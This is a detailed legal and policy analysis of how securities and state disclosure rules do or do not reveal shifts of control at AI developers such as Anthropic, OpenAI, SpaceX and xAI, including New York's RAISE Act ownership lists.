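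The sale of a whole company can stay secret even when many people know about it. Boone and Mulherin (2007), in *How Are Firms Sold?*, used the documents filed after each deal to reconstruct the sale of 400 American companies in the 1990s. Roughly half had gone through a private auction. The seller typically approached about twenty possible buyers, and about seven signed confidentiality agreements, yet the public usually saw only one bidder. The possible buyers had good commercial reasons to keep quiet, and most had no wish to stop the sale. A coalition trying to remove a popular chief executive couldn't count on twenty outsiders to be as discreet.

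Such talks can go on for years. Basic Incorporated, a listed supplier to the steel industry, began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in September 1976 and announced the deal in December 1978. In between, it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, and the Supreme Court held in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) that merger talks can be material to investors well before the parties agree terms, so a company that lies about them may be liable. The court also noted that silence isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to speak, so a listed company with no such duty can still answer every question about control with "no comment".

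#### Musk's late filing at Twitter

Filing deadlines also work only if people meet them. According to the SEC's complaint, Musk passed 5% of Twitter on 14 March 2022, so his filing was due on 24 March. He filed on 4 April, 11 days late, by which time he owned more than 9% of the company. Twitter's share price rose more than 27% that day. The SEC alleges that Musk spent more than $500 million on shares after the deadline, and that he paid at least $150 million less than he would have if the market had known about his stake.

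He had also been talking to Twitter's leaders about a board seat since late March. He nevertheless filed first on Schedule 13G, the form for investors who aren't seeking influence. He filed a Schedule 13D the next day, after Twitter had agreed to appoint him.

The SEC sued in January 2025, nearly three years later, and asked the court to make Musk give up the alleged saving and pay a penalty. His lawyer played the case down as a dispute over one late form. The status of the case in December 2026 is unconfirmed. The lawsuit came too late to help anyone who might have opposed him, because he had bought the whole company by October 2022. A shorter deadline does little to stop an investor who is prepared to miss it and pay later. Under the present rule, Musk's filing would have been due on 21 March, and filing on the same date as he did would have made it 14 days late.

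### Control through special shares at Anthropic

All of this concerns ordinary voting shares. Of Anthropic's five classes of stock, the two that matter most for control are unlisted and have one share each: Founder LLC's Class F share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's board-electing share, which Anthropic calls Class T. Neither holder needs a financial stake to keep its power. New share issues don't dilute these votes either, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. A struggle for control of Anthropic could therefore take place inside the LLC or the trust without any listed shares changing hands.

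#### Inside Founder LLC

Each founder in the LLC has one vote, but the LLC doesn't include everyone usually listed as a founder. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann isn't a member, though the prospectus says he is often called a co-founder.

Departures can also lower the number of votes needed for a majority. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on an early copy of the filing, says that a founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". A majority takes four votes when there are six or seven members, three when there are four or five, and two when there are three. Three allied founders who can't direct the vote today could therefore do so after two others left.

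If the LLC's members deadlock, the Class F share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's reading of Anthropic's successive drafts. Seven members can't tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, but six can split 3–3, which would pass the decision to the Class A holders. The founders' own Class A shares, nearly 22% of the class, would then count for about twice as much as usual. A faction that expected to lose inside the LLC but had allies among the large investors would have a reason to want a tie.

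Outsiders might not learn of a departure for months. Item 5.02 of Form 8-K covers directors and a short list of top officers, so Anthropic would have to report within four business days if Dario or Daniela Amodei gave up a post. The item doesn't cover membership of a shareholder's LLC, and no other item clearly applies if another founder leaves the LLC but stays on as a researcher. Anthropic would probably have to disclose that change in its next annual proxy statement, which must list the holders of more than 5% of any voting class, whether or not the class is listed. If the founder left in May, just after a proxy statement came out, the next one could be eleven months away.

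The founders lose their power only if the LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F share for nothing, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The whole process takes 540 days, or about eighteen months. The Straits Times reports that successors count alongside founders, so replacing a founder could keep the share in place. After the founders' power ends, the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. A new majority of shareholders would therefore need at least two annual elections to replace most of the board.

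#### Inside the trust

The trust is meant to have five trustees. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written shortly before the prospectus came out, says the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. At that point neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and loops noted that the trust didn't have to make public filings of its own. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque.

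Anthropic's listing improved disclosure somewhat. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company published 33 exhibits with its S-1. Anthropic would also have to file a Form 8-K if it materially amended an important agreement to which it is a party. But an agreement among three trustees about whom to appoint probably requires no filing, because it isn't a contract with Anthropic and involves no registered shares.

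The trustees have a right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but acting alone they could replace only three, one short of a majority. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board on which the trust fills three seats directly and the other shareholders fill three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Anthropic has used its exemption as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

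Membership of the nominating committee is therefore valuable, and a coalition could change it without prompt disclosure. When Anthropic appoints a new director, it must name the director's committees on Form 8-K if it has settled them by then. It doesn't have to file one when the board moves a sitting director from one committee to another. A reshuffle in June might become public only in the following spring's proxy statement, and by then the new committee could have approved or blocked a candidate for the deciding seat.

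If the trust replaced its three directors, the other shareholders would probably get no warning. The information statement that precedes action by written consent goes only to holders entitled to vote on the matter, and Class A holders have no vote on the trust's seats. The ten-day notice under Rule 14f-1 doesn't apply either, because the trust hasn't just bought a stake. The first required disclosure would be a Form 8-K, due four business days after the new directors are in place.

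#### The employees' votes

The Substack newsletter thezvi, in a close reading of the S-1, concludes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust, but the founders would find it hard to seek the employees' votes in secret. Employees other than the founders vote on certain matters through Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The federal proxy rules cover requests for votes only on registered shares, so if Class E is unregistered, the founders could canvass its holders without a public proxy statement. They would need one if the same step also required Class A votes and they sought proxies for them. In practice, secrecy depends more on how many people they would have to ask than on whether they must file. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and a campaign among even the few hundred with the largest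 pledges would surely leak.

| Shift at Anthropic | Filing it would probably trigger | When shareholders would learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Four founders agree how to cast the Class F share | None, if the pact leaves out their Class A shares | At the vote, or when someone publishes the proposal |
| A founder leaves the LLC but holds no board seat or top office | No specific item | Next annual proxy statement |
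| A founder leaves the board or a top office | Form 8-K, Item 5.02 | Within 4 business days |
| The trustees replace a trustee | No specific item | When Anthropic or the trust chooses to announce it, or in the next proxy statement |
| Three trustees agree to replace directors | None | When the directors change |
| The trust replaces a director | Form 8-K, Item 5.02 | Within 4 business days afterwards |
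| The board changes its nominating committee | None, if all members are sitting directors | Next annual proxy statement |
| The Class F or Class T share passes to a new owner | Form 8-K, Item 5.01, if control changes | Within 4 business days afterwards |

These answers rest on the general wording of the rules because the SEC has issued no known guidance on a structure like this one. Item 5.01 is the hardest to apply. A lawyer could argue that three new allies on a board of five trustees amount to a change of control. Anthropic's directors would have to decide whether they do, and some of those directors might owe their seats to the new trustees.

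Securities law requires detailed disclosure of a small sale of shares, but no equivalent form exists for the replacement of one of the five people who choose directors. *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) reports that on 27 November Anthropic's finance chief exercised options on 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold them at average prices of $90.00 and $91.87. He raised about $75 million from roughly 0.01% of the Class A stock. Outsiders can read the price of each batch to a hundredth of a cent.

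### One controller at SpaceX

Power at SpaceX is much simpler to trace. Musk holds 82% of the votes through shares, and he could lose 30 percentage points and still outvote all the other holders combined. He must report his trades on Form 4, and a transfer of his controlling stake would fall under Item 5.01.

But Musk doesn't need anyone's agreement, so no group forms for anyone to discover. He can decide alone to replace the board, and he doesn't have to reveal the decision until the company must report a step toward it or notify shareholders of one. Securities law makes his control of SpaceX clear but gives little warning of how he is about to use it.

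Anthropic's founders and trustees need each other's votes, so a plan to take control has more chances to leak. Quietly taking control of Anthropic would probably be harder than it would be for Musk to redirect SpaceX, even though the filing rules cover less of Anthropic's internal politics. An employee or trustee who refuses to join a plan may be able to stop it.

### Taking control of the AI systems

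A coalition that wants command of the AI may not need the votes. Command comes from holding the model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), the computing power to run them, and the access rights that determine who may use a model, alter it or switch off its safeguards. Someone with all three can use the company's most capable system regardless of who owns the shares.

A chief executive and two senior engineers could rewrite the permissions on an unreleased model so that only they can run it without leaving a record. This alone would not trigger Schedule 13D, the proxy rules or the Form 8-K items on control, because those rules apply only when someone buys shares or asks shareholders for a vote, a director or officer leaves, or the company signs a contract.

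Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An engineer who copied the weights without permission could cause such an incident. But an incident has to involve something unauthorised, and in this example the people who grant permission are in the coalition. They might also help decide whether the event was material.

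Item 2.01 covers the sale or transfer of a significant amount of assets outside the ordinary course of business. If the assets don't amount to a business, the test compares their book value, or the price paid, with 10% of the company's total assets. Companies generally have to record research as an expense when it happens, so a model that cost billions to train may have almost no book value. Moving its weights to an affiliate for a nominal price might not meet the test, and changing who can use them inside the company certainly wouldn't.

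Disclosure about computing power is better, at least for deals between companies. Thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, and the company would probably have to report another contract on which its business substantially depended. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. The S-1 exhibits revealed this form of influence, which doesn't rely on votes. Outsiders can learn from these documents which companies supply the chips and the money, but not which executive can redirect ten thousand chips from customers to a private project.

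Outsiders would also struggle to recognise a change, because they don't know who holds this authority now. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, found that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor he interviewed, hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. If the chief executive took that decision away from a committee of researchers, no published rule would have changed.

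The trust could respond only indirectly, by replacing directors and relying on the new board to act. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust couldn't remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the 2026 prospectus either. The trustees may at least hear of some moves early. Under the charter in force just before the listing, loops reports, Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. That duty is more useful against a secret sale of the weights than against a change of permissions, which involves no transfer.

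Even less has to be disclosed when the AI developer is part of a larger listed company. The head of Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI may control some of the world's most capable models, but Alphabet or SpaceX would have to report that person's replacement only if the person also counted as one of the parent company's top officers.

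## What must a private AI developer still disclose, and to whom?

OpenAI doesn't have to file a Form 8-K when its board changes, and its investors don't have to file a Schedule 13D when they agree to vote together. Under a few of the disclosure duties that still apply, regulators or investors with special rights learn of a control move before it takes effect, usually in confidence. The public mostly learns afterwards, from records that rarely show who agreed to what. From 1 January 2027, a New York law will also require a list of large owners, but the list will go to a state office that has no clear duty to publish it.

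The table covers a private developer incorporated in Delaware, as OpenAI's operating company is.

| Duty | Who learns | Before or after the step | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a charter amendment with the state | Anyone who asks for a copy | Usually as it takes effect | No separate deadline |
| Name the directors in a Delaware annual report | Anyone who asks for a copy | After | By 1 March each year |
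| File a notice of a private share sale (Form D) | The public | After | 15 days after the first sale |
| File the OpenAI Foundation's tax return | The public | After | Up to 22 months |
| Report who controls a UK company | The public | After | Generally 14 days |
| Notify a large purchase of voting shares | Federal competition agencies | Before | Usually a 30-day wait |
| Declare certain foreign investments | A federal committee | Before | At least 30 days |
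| Warn of significant governance changes (OpenAI only) | Delaware's attorney general | Before | Number of days unconfirmed |
| Call a shareholder meeting | Shareholders with a vote | Before | 10 to 60 days |
| Report a decision by written consent | Voting shareholders who didn't sign | After | "Prompt" |
| Ask for a consent that a contract requires | The investors who hold the veto | Before | As the contract provides |
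| List large owners under New York law | A state office | After | On a "material change", with no number of days |

### What the public can look up

A Delaware corporation can change its charter only by filing a certificate of amendment with the state. The amendment takes effect on filing unless the certificate names a later date, up to 90 days ahead. Anyone can order a copy for a fee. Charter filings are the best public record of how a private company is controlled, because they contain the rules on which shares elect directors and how many votes each share has.

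But Delaware doesn't alert anyone to a new filing, and a company can file within hours of getting its shareholders' signatures. Outsiders have to think to check for one, and few do, as xAI's little-noticed charter change in Nevada showed.

A coalition may also be able to make its change in the bylaws or a contract instead of the charter. Companies don't file their bylaws with Delaware. Since August 2024, section 122(18) of the state's corporation law has also let a company agree by contract not to take certain steps without a particular shareholder's consent. An investor could get a veto over the choice of chief executive this way, and no public office would receive the contract. A listed company would probably have to report the same contract on Form 8-K.

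Changes of directors reach the public record slowly. Every Delaware corporation files an annual report listing its current directors by 1 March. If the board of a private developer replaced two directors on 1 June 2026, the new names would be due on 1 March 2027, nine months later. The report wouldn't include the reason for the change or who chose the new directors.

#### Notices of share sales

A private company that sells shares under the SEC's Regulation D, the usual exemption for large private funding rounds, must file a short notice called Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The form lists the company's directors and executive officers, the amount raised and the number of investors. xAI's notice of December 2024, for instance, reported that 97 investors had put in about $6 billion. The form doesn't name the investors or describe their votes, vetoes or board seats.

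Form D can still reveal a new director sooner than the Delaware report would, if a funding round happens to follow the appointment. But a company can avoid the form by relying on the Securities Act's general exemption for private sales instead of Regulation D. The form also doesn't cover a coalition that already holds the votes it needs, because it can act without a sale of securities.

#### The OpenAI Foundation's tax return

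The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, files an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service that the public can read. The standard return for charities, Form 990, lists directors and senior officers, describes significant changes to the charity's governing documents, and names its related organisations. Most owners of private companies disclose less about themselves.

However, the return can come long after the change it reports. The return for a calendar year is due in the middle of the following May, and an automatic extension moves the deadline to November. If the Foundation had rewritten its bylaws on 2 January 2026, it could have waited until 15 November 2027 to report the change, more than 22 months later. The return might help a historian or a court, but it would come too late for anyone to use it to stop the change.

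#### The British register

Britain makes private companies disclose more about who controls them. Its register of people with significant control is free to search online. It covers anyone who holds more than 25% of a UK company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its board, or otherwise has significant influence over it. A company generally has 14 days to report a change.

The British rules also cover shareholders who agree to exercise all or nearly all of their rights jointly, in a way settled in advance. Each counts as holding the combined stake. Three founders of a British AI company with 10% each and such an agreement would all have to be listed, although none would have to be without it.

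The register is much less useful for an American developer with a British subsidiary. When the parent is an unlisted foreign company, the subsidiary must name any person who controls the chain of ownership, which normally takes a majority stake. No one has a majority stake in OpenAI, and the Foundation has no shareholders, so the entry for a British subsidiary would probably name nobody. But a founder who held most of the votes in a private American parent would be named.

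### What regulators hear before a deal closes

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires the parties to a large acquisition to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. In 2026 the basic threshold is a holding worth $133.9 million. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that is less than 0.02% of the company. The penalty for closing early is more than $50,000 a day.

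Most investors in a funding round avoid the filing through an exemption for purchases of up to 10% made solely for investment. At OpenAI's valuation, that would cover a stake of up to $85 billion. An investor who means to influence basic business decisions, for example by proposing directors, can't use the exemption. An investor acting as part of a coalition should therefore notify the agencies and wait before buying voting shares.

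The notification requirement has two gaps. A pact among existing shareholders doesn't require a notification because it involves no purchase. The Act also counts only securities that carry a vote for directors. The Foundation has the sole right to appoint the directors of OpenAI's operating company, and if other OpenAI shares carry no such vote, buying them may not require a notification.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review a deal when the buyer is foreign. It can also review small stakes that come with a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in decisions about sensitive technology. Most filings are voluntary, but the parties must file a declaration at least 30 days before closing for some investments in technology that needs an export licence, and for some purchases of 25%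 or more by an investor in which a foreign government has a large interest. A sovereign fund with 3% of an AI developer and no special rights would often not have to file.

Both sets of filings are confidential by law, but they can still alert an agency to a plan in time to oppose it before closing. However, the competition agencies consider whether a deal would reduce competition, and CFIUS considers whether it threatens national security. A plan by three American directors and a domestic investor to dismiss a chief executive might pass both tests, and none of these bodies would tell the other directors about it.

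### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

No general American law requires a private company to notify a public official before it changes how its board works. OpenAI has promised to do so because it began as a charity. On 28 October 2025 it reorganised its business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, oversee charitable assets and could have sued to block the change. Both let it proceed in return for commitments from OpenAI. Delaware's Kathy Jennings recorded them in a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding.

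Under the Delaware terms, the Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair cannot sit on the Group's board but can observe its meetings, so one person outside that board should hear of a plan once it is raised at a meeting.

OpenAI must also give Jennings's office advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Her announcement doesn't specify the notice period, which remains unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether California has a matching right. A week would give lawyers in her office time to ask questions, and a month would probably be enough to prepare a lawsuit.

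OpenAI must tell Delaware about significant changes to its formal rules before making them. This could give earlier warning than a stock market listing, since a listed company reports a bylaw change only afterwards. The notice goes to an official who can sue, but shareholders, staff and the public may not hear about it.

It is a weaker guard against a change of directors. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. If a majority of them agreed to replace a colleague who opposed the chief executive, OpenAI could argue that this changed the board's membership but not its governance. OpenAI also judges first whether a change is significant, and an agreement among directors to act next month is not yet a change.

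The Foundation is also less separate from the company than it appears on the chart. In October 2025 nearly the same people sat on both boards. The Delaware terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the safety committee's chair, who don't also sit on the Group's board. A coalition with a majority on one board could therefore have a majority on both, which would give it influence over the body that can remove the company's directors.

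### What existing investors are told

Delaware law requires a company to give 10 to 60 days' notice of a shareholder meeting to everyone entitled to vote at it. But if holders with enough votes sign written consents instead, section 228(e) requires only "prompt" notice after the decision, and only to voting holders who didn't sign.

Suppose holders of 60% of a private developer's votes sign consents on 1 June 2026 to change how the board is elected. The company files the amendment that afternoon, and it takes effect immediately. If the notice goes out on 15 June, the other holders learn of the change two weeks after it took effect. At a listed company, the information statement would have made the amendment public about 30 days before it took effect. Relative to the effective date, the private company's other holders therefore learn of the change about six weeks later. The coalition can also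 collect signatures early, since a consent may specify that it takes effect up to 60 days later.

Delaware courts have generally treated the notice as a duty that arises afterward, so a late notice doesn't undo the decision. *Carsanaro v. Bloodhound Technologies*, a 2013 Delaware Court of Chancery case, shows how badly notice can fail. A founder and early employees of a software company said they first learned how far years of share issues had diluted them when the company was sold in 2011 for $82.5 million. Their shares were worth less than $36,000. The court let much of their case proceed, even though some of the share issues were about a decade old.

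Shareholders who can't vote on a matter have no right to notice of it under section 228(e). OpenAI's investors have no vote when the OpenAI Foundation uses its sole right to appoint a director, so the section doesn't entitle them to notice of the appointment.

#### Rights written into contracts

Large investors usually negotiate rights beyond those that company law gives them. In a typical American venture financing, major investors get quarterly accounts, an annual budget and sometimes a board seat or an observer. Their preferred shares often carry vetoes over changes to the size of the board, charter amendments that harm them, and a sale of the company. The company has to ask veto holders before it acts, so they learn of the change in advance and can block it, and a strong veto can therefore protect an investor better than any SEC filing.

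How much this helps outsiders depends on who holds the veto. The usual terms let holders of a majority of the preferred shares consent for all preferred holders. If the coalition includes the two largest investors, they may be able to waive the veto themselves, and a smaller fund may learn of it only from the notice of written consent. Confidentiality terms also usually bar investors from telling staff or the press what they learn.

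A majority of holders can sometimes take away an investor's right to information too. Palantir, the data analysis company, was still private in 2016 when one investor, KT4 Partners, asked for information under its investor agreement. Palantir and other holders soon amended the agreement so that KT4 lost that right. KT4 sued under Delaware's inspection law. More than two years after the change, the state's Supreme Court ruled in *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019) that KT4 could have emails about the amendments, because Palantir had handled the matter informally by email.

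#### Asking to see the records

Any shareholder of a Delaware corporation can ask to inspect its records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The company has five business days to respond before the shareholder can sue. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right by listing in section 220 the records that a shareholder can normally obtain, including the charter, the bylaws, board minutes, papers given to the board, and contracts made under section 122(18). The request must describe its purpose and the records sought with reasonable particularity.

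The list covers the documents that would show a completed change, so it helps an investor who suspects that the bylaws have been rewritten. It generally leaves out emails and text messages, where members of a coalition would first reach agreement. If the company never kept proper minutes, a court can still order it to produce a substitute. Otherwise, a shareholder who wants more must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential, which is difficult for someone who doesn't yet know what happened.

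Employees are in a weaker position than other investors. Options and promises of future stock don't make someone a shareholder, so many staff have no inspection right, and start-ups commonly ask those who do hold shares to waive it. The SEC's Rule 701 requires a private company that sells its staff more than $10 million of securities in twelve months to give them financial statements and a description of the risks. A fair description might mention that a few people control the votes, but the rule sets no disclosure deadline triggered by a change of control.

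Staff get firmer rights in a tender offer. Rule 14e-1 covers unregistered shares, so an offer for a private company's shares must also stay open for at least 20 business days. But the buyer doesn't have to file a Schedule TO, so the public may not learn of the offer.

### New York's list of large owners

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to give the federal government a register of who owned American companies. It required most small companies to report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury, anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. On 21 March 2025 the agency issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state still had to report, and they didn't have to name American owners.

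The rule made little direct difference to the largest AI developers, because the Act already exempted companies with more than 20 full-time US employees, more than $5 million in US sales and a US office. But the Act did cover many small shell companies, and a coalition might use one to pool its shares. Under the earlier rules, the shell would have had to report a change in who controlled it within 30 days. The public could not see the register, so the exemption mainly removed a source of information for investigators.

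New York has taken the opposite approach for AI in section 1428 of its General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The section applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It applies only if the company develops, deploys or operates a model at least partly in New York, so a company headquartered in California can still be covered.

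According to the official text in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It must also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement gives the developer's names and addresses, three contacts and a list of owners:

- A privately held developer lists everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, and everyone who did so in the past five years.
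- A publicly traded developer lists only those who beneficially own 50% or more at the time of registration.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services receives the statements. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and has told developers to register by 1 January.

#### What the list would show

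The lower threshold for private companies covers some of what securities law leaves out. If the holders of 5% of a listed company's voting shares are already on public record, New York has little reason to ask for their names too. The five-year look-back could also show that a large early investor had sold out, which an outsider would otherwise struggle to discover at a private company.

OpenAI is so large, though, that an investor could hold $42 billion of its stock at the March valuation and still fall below the 5% threshold for the list. The two largest holders on it would already be known, since OpenAI announced in October 2025 that the Foundation held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. The list doesn't cover board seats, vetoes or special shares, so it wouldn't show that the Foundation appoints the whole board while holding about a quarter of the stock.

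The section also doesn't define an "interest", so it's unclear whom a listed company must name. If an interest means votes, Anthropic would have to list Founder LLC, which has 50.1% of them, but if it means a share of the company's value, Anthropic may have no one to list. The same question applies to Elon Musk's votes in SpaceX. It's also unclear which rule covers SpaceXAI, which is arguably private because no one can buy its shares, though its ultimate parent is listed. The section applies the 5% rule if either company is private and the 50% rule if either is publicly traded, so on a literal reading both apply.

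#### Will New York publish the owners?

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but nothing in the section requires it to publish who owns them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reads this as a public list of developers, which is the natural reading. On that reading, the public would learn that OpenAI had registered but not who owns it.

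The legislature would hardly have needed to exclude contact details from publication if the office were publishing only company names. The exception suggests that the office may publish other parts of the statement, but not that it must, and the section doesn't mention the owners in this context.

A journalist or shareholder could request the ownership list under New York's Freedom of Information Law. The amending bill, A. 9449, on the New York State Senate website, exempts safety incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use, but not disclosure statements. A developer could still object that its ownership is a trade secret or that release would harm its competitive position, and the dispute might take months. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that the office can add "reporting or publication requirements", so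 it could settle the question in advance. No rule on the ownership lists is known as of December 2026.

#### How soon must a developer refile?

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model passes to someone else or the reported information changes materially. Davis Polk, another law firm, lists a change in ownership as an example of a material change. The statute doesn't set a number of days for early renewal, and National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, repeats the triggers without giving a deadline.

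A developer needs a "current" statement to operate, so on the strictest reading it must refile at once. A company could reply that it needs a reasonable time to find out who its owners are. It has room to argue this because the Act sets no deadline for refiling, although it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and 30 days to publish a material change to a safety framework.

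Under one of the triggers, the developer would have to renew its statement if a coalition moved ownership of a model from the developer to an affiliate, even if the model had almost no book value. Securities law can miss such a transfer. However, the section's list of contents doesn't include a description of the transfer, so the form would have to require one.

#### Does a voting pact count?

The Act's disclosure section might cover investors who act together, though it has no clear rule on groups like the SEC's. It requires disclosure of "persons or entities" that beneficially own 5%, but doesn't define beneficial ownership. The Act does define a person, and Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026) shows that the definition ends with any "group of persons acting in concert". Under that wording, two investors with 3% each who agree to vote together could count as one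 person with 6%.

The argument is untested and has weaknesses. The definition applies to the whole Act and seems meant mainly to stop a developer from escaping it by organising itself in an unusual way. Acting together also isn't the same as owning together. A lawyer for the two investors would say that each owns 3% and that the section is about ownership. The office could remove the doubt by asking on its form about voting agreements, since the statement must contain all the information the office requires.

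Two investors who each own 4% of OpenAI might agree on Monday 1 March 2027 to vote for a new chief executive's allies. If OpenAI were listed and their stakes were registered voting shares, they would have to file a Schedule 13D describing the plan by Monday 8 March. Under New York's section 1428, disclosure would depend on OpenAI learning of the pact and accepting that it created a new owner. Otherwise, the next routine renewal would fall around the start of 2029. Even a complete filing would give only names, because the section doesn't require owners to state their intentions.

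#### The cost of not filing

After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. It can also recover any unpaid share of the scheme's costs. A developer that failed to file for a full year could owe $365,000 in penalties, which is less than the competition agencies can seek for closing a merger eight days too early.

The attorney general has a stronger sanction, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, when a large developer fails to transmit a required document. These documents include the disclosure statement, according to Wiley's alert. But the money would hardly deter a coalition that expected to gain control of OpenAI. The section attaches only financial penalties to the ban on operating without a current statement. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would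 act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

A federal challenge could also weaken the law. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names New York's law as a possible prime target.

#### Disclosure about command of the models

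Other parts of the RAISE Act bear more directly on who commands an AI system, and they apply equally to listed and private developers. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its internal governance of catastrophic risk and how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, including by insiders. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It may redact details to protect trade secrets or security.

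A chief executive who formally abolished a published rule that two people must approve access to the weights would therefore probably have to disclose the change within a month. Ignoring the rule would put the company in breach of its own framework, which is itself a violation, but the breach would not automatically become public. Unauthorised access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so quietly copying them usually wouldn't trigger the 72-hour reporting deadline.

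The office will also receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, normally every quarter and in confidence. The developer writes the summary and, under current guidance, has 30 days after the quarter ends to submit it, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's Act has no whistleblower protection for an employee who knows a summary is false and reports it, although California's equivalent law does protect employees who report.

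## How long have control changes at private AI developers gone unnoticed?

By 9 May 2024, xAI had given up the legal status that bound it to a social purpose. It did not announce the change, which became public 473 days later, when CNBC reported it on 25 August 2025. For up to 995 days, the press did not report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally owned a fund that carried the company's name. But the public learned within an hour that OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in 2023, and the press learned of the Anthropic founders' plan for voting control about three months before it took effect.

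Each of these gaps is the time between the act and the first public report. The gaps exclude planning time, and they overstate how long the act went unnoticed whenever an investor or director who could object knew about it before the press did.

### xAI's lost benefit status

Musk set up xAI in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. Its charter committed it to a positive effect on society and the environment. Nevada law also required it to have an outsider assess its compliance each year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder. Those duties ended when xAI gave up the status. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays the CNBC story, uses records from Nevada's secretary of state to date the change to May 2024. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time.

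CNBC got the records from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that uses the courts to reduce risks from AI and biotechnology. LASST says it examined xAI's filings and found that the company was no longer a public benefit corporation, despite what xAI had told the public and at least one court. Musk's lawyer still called xAI a public benefit corporation in a court filing in May 2025, a year after the change. He may have copied an old description, but the error suggests that even people working for Musk didn't check.

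Checking would have been easy, because Nevada's business portal lists every filing a company has made, with its date and type. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from that portal, shows two entries for X.AI Corp., its articles of incorporation and its initial list of officers, both dated 9 March 2023. Someone made the printout on 14 April 2023, the day newspapers reported that Musk had founded an AI company. The same search after 9 May 2024 should have turned up a new entry. But Nevada, like Delaware, doesn't alert anyone to new filings, and few people search a register again for a company whose status they think they know.

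Investors who could have objected probably learned of the change much sooner than 473 days after it happened. Nevada generally requires holders of two-thirds of the votes to approve the end of benefit status, so the largest shareholders must have known. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round on 26 May 2024, seventeen days after the change, and large investors normally read the charter before they pay. Small shareholders and staff were more likely to miss it. Nevada lets a majority act by written consent without notifying the other holders, whereas Delaware requires prompt notice afterwards.

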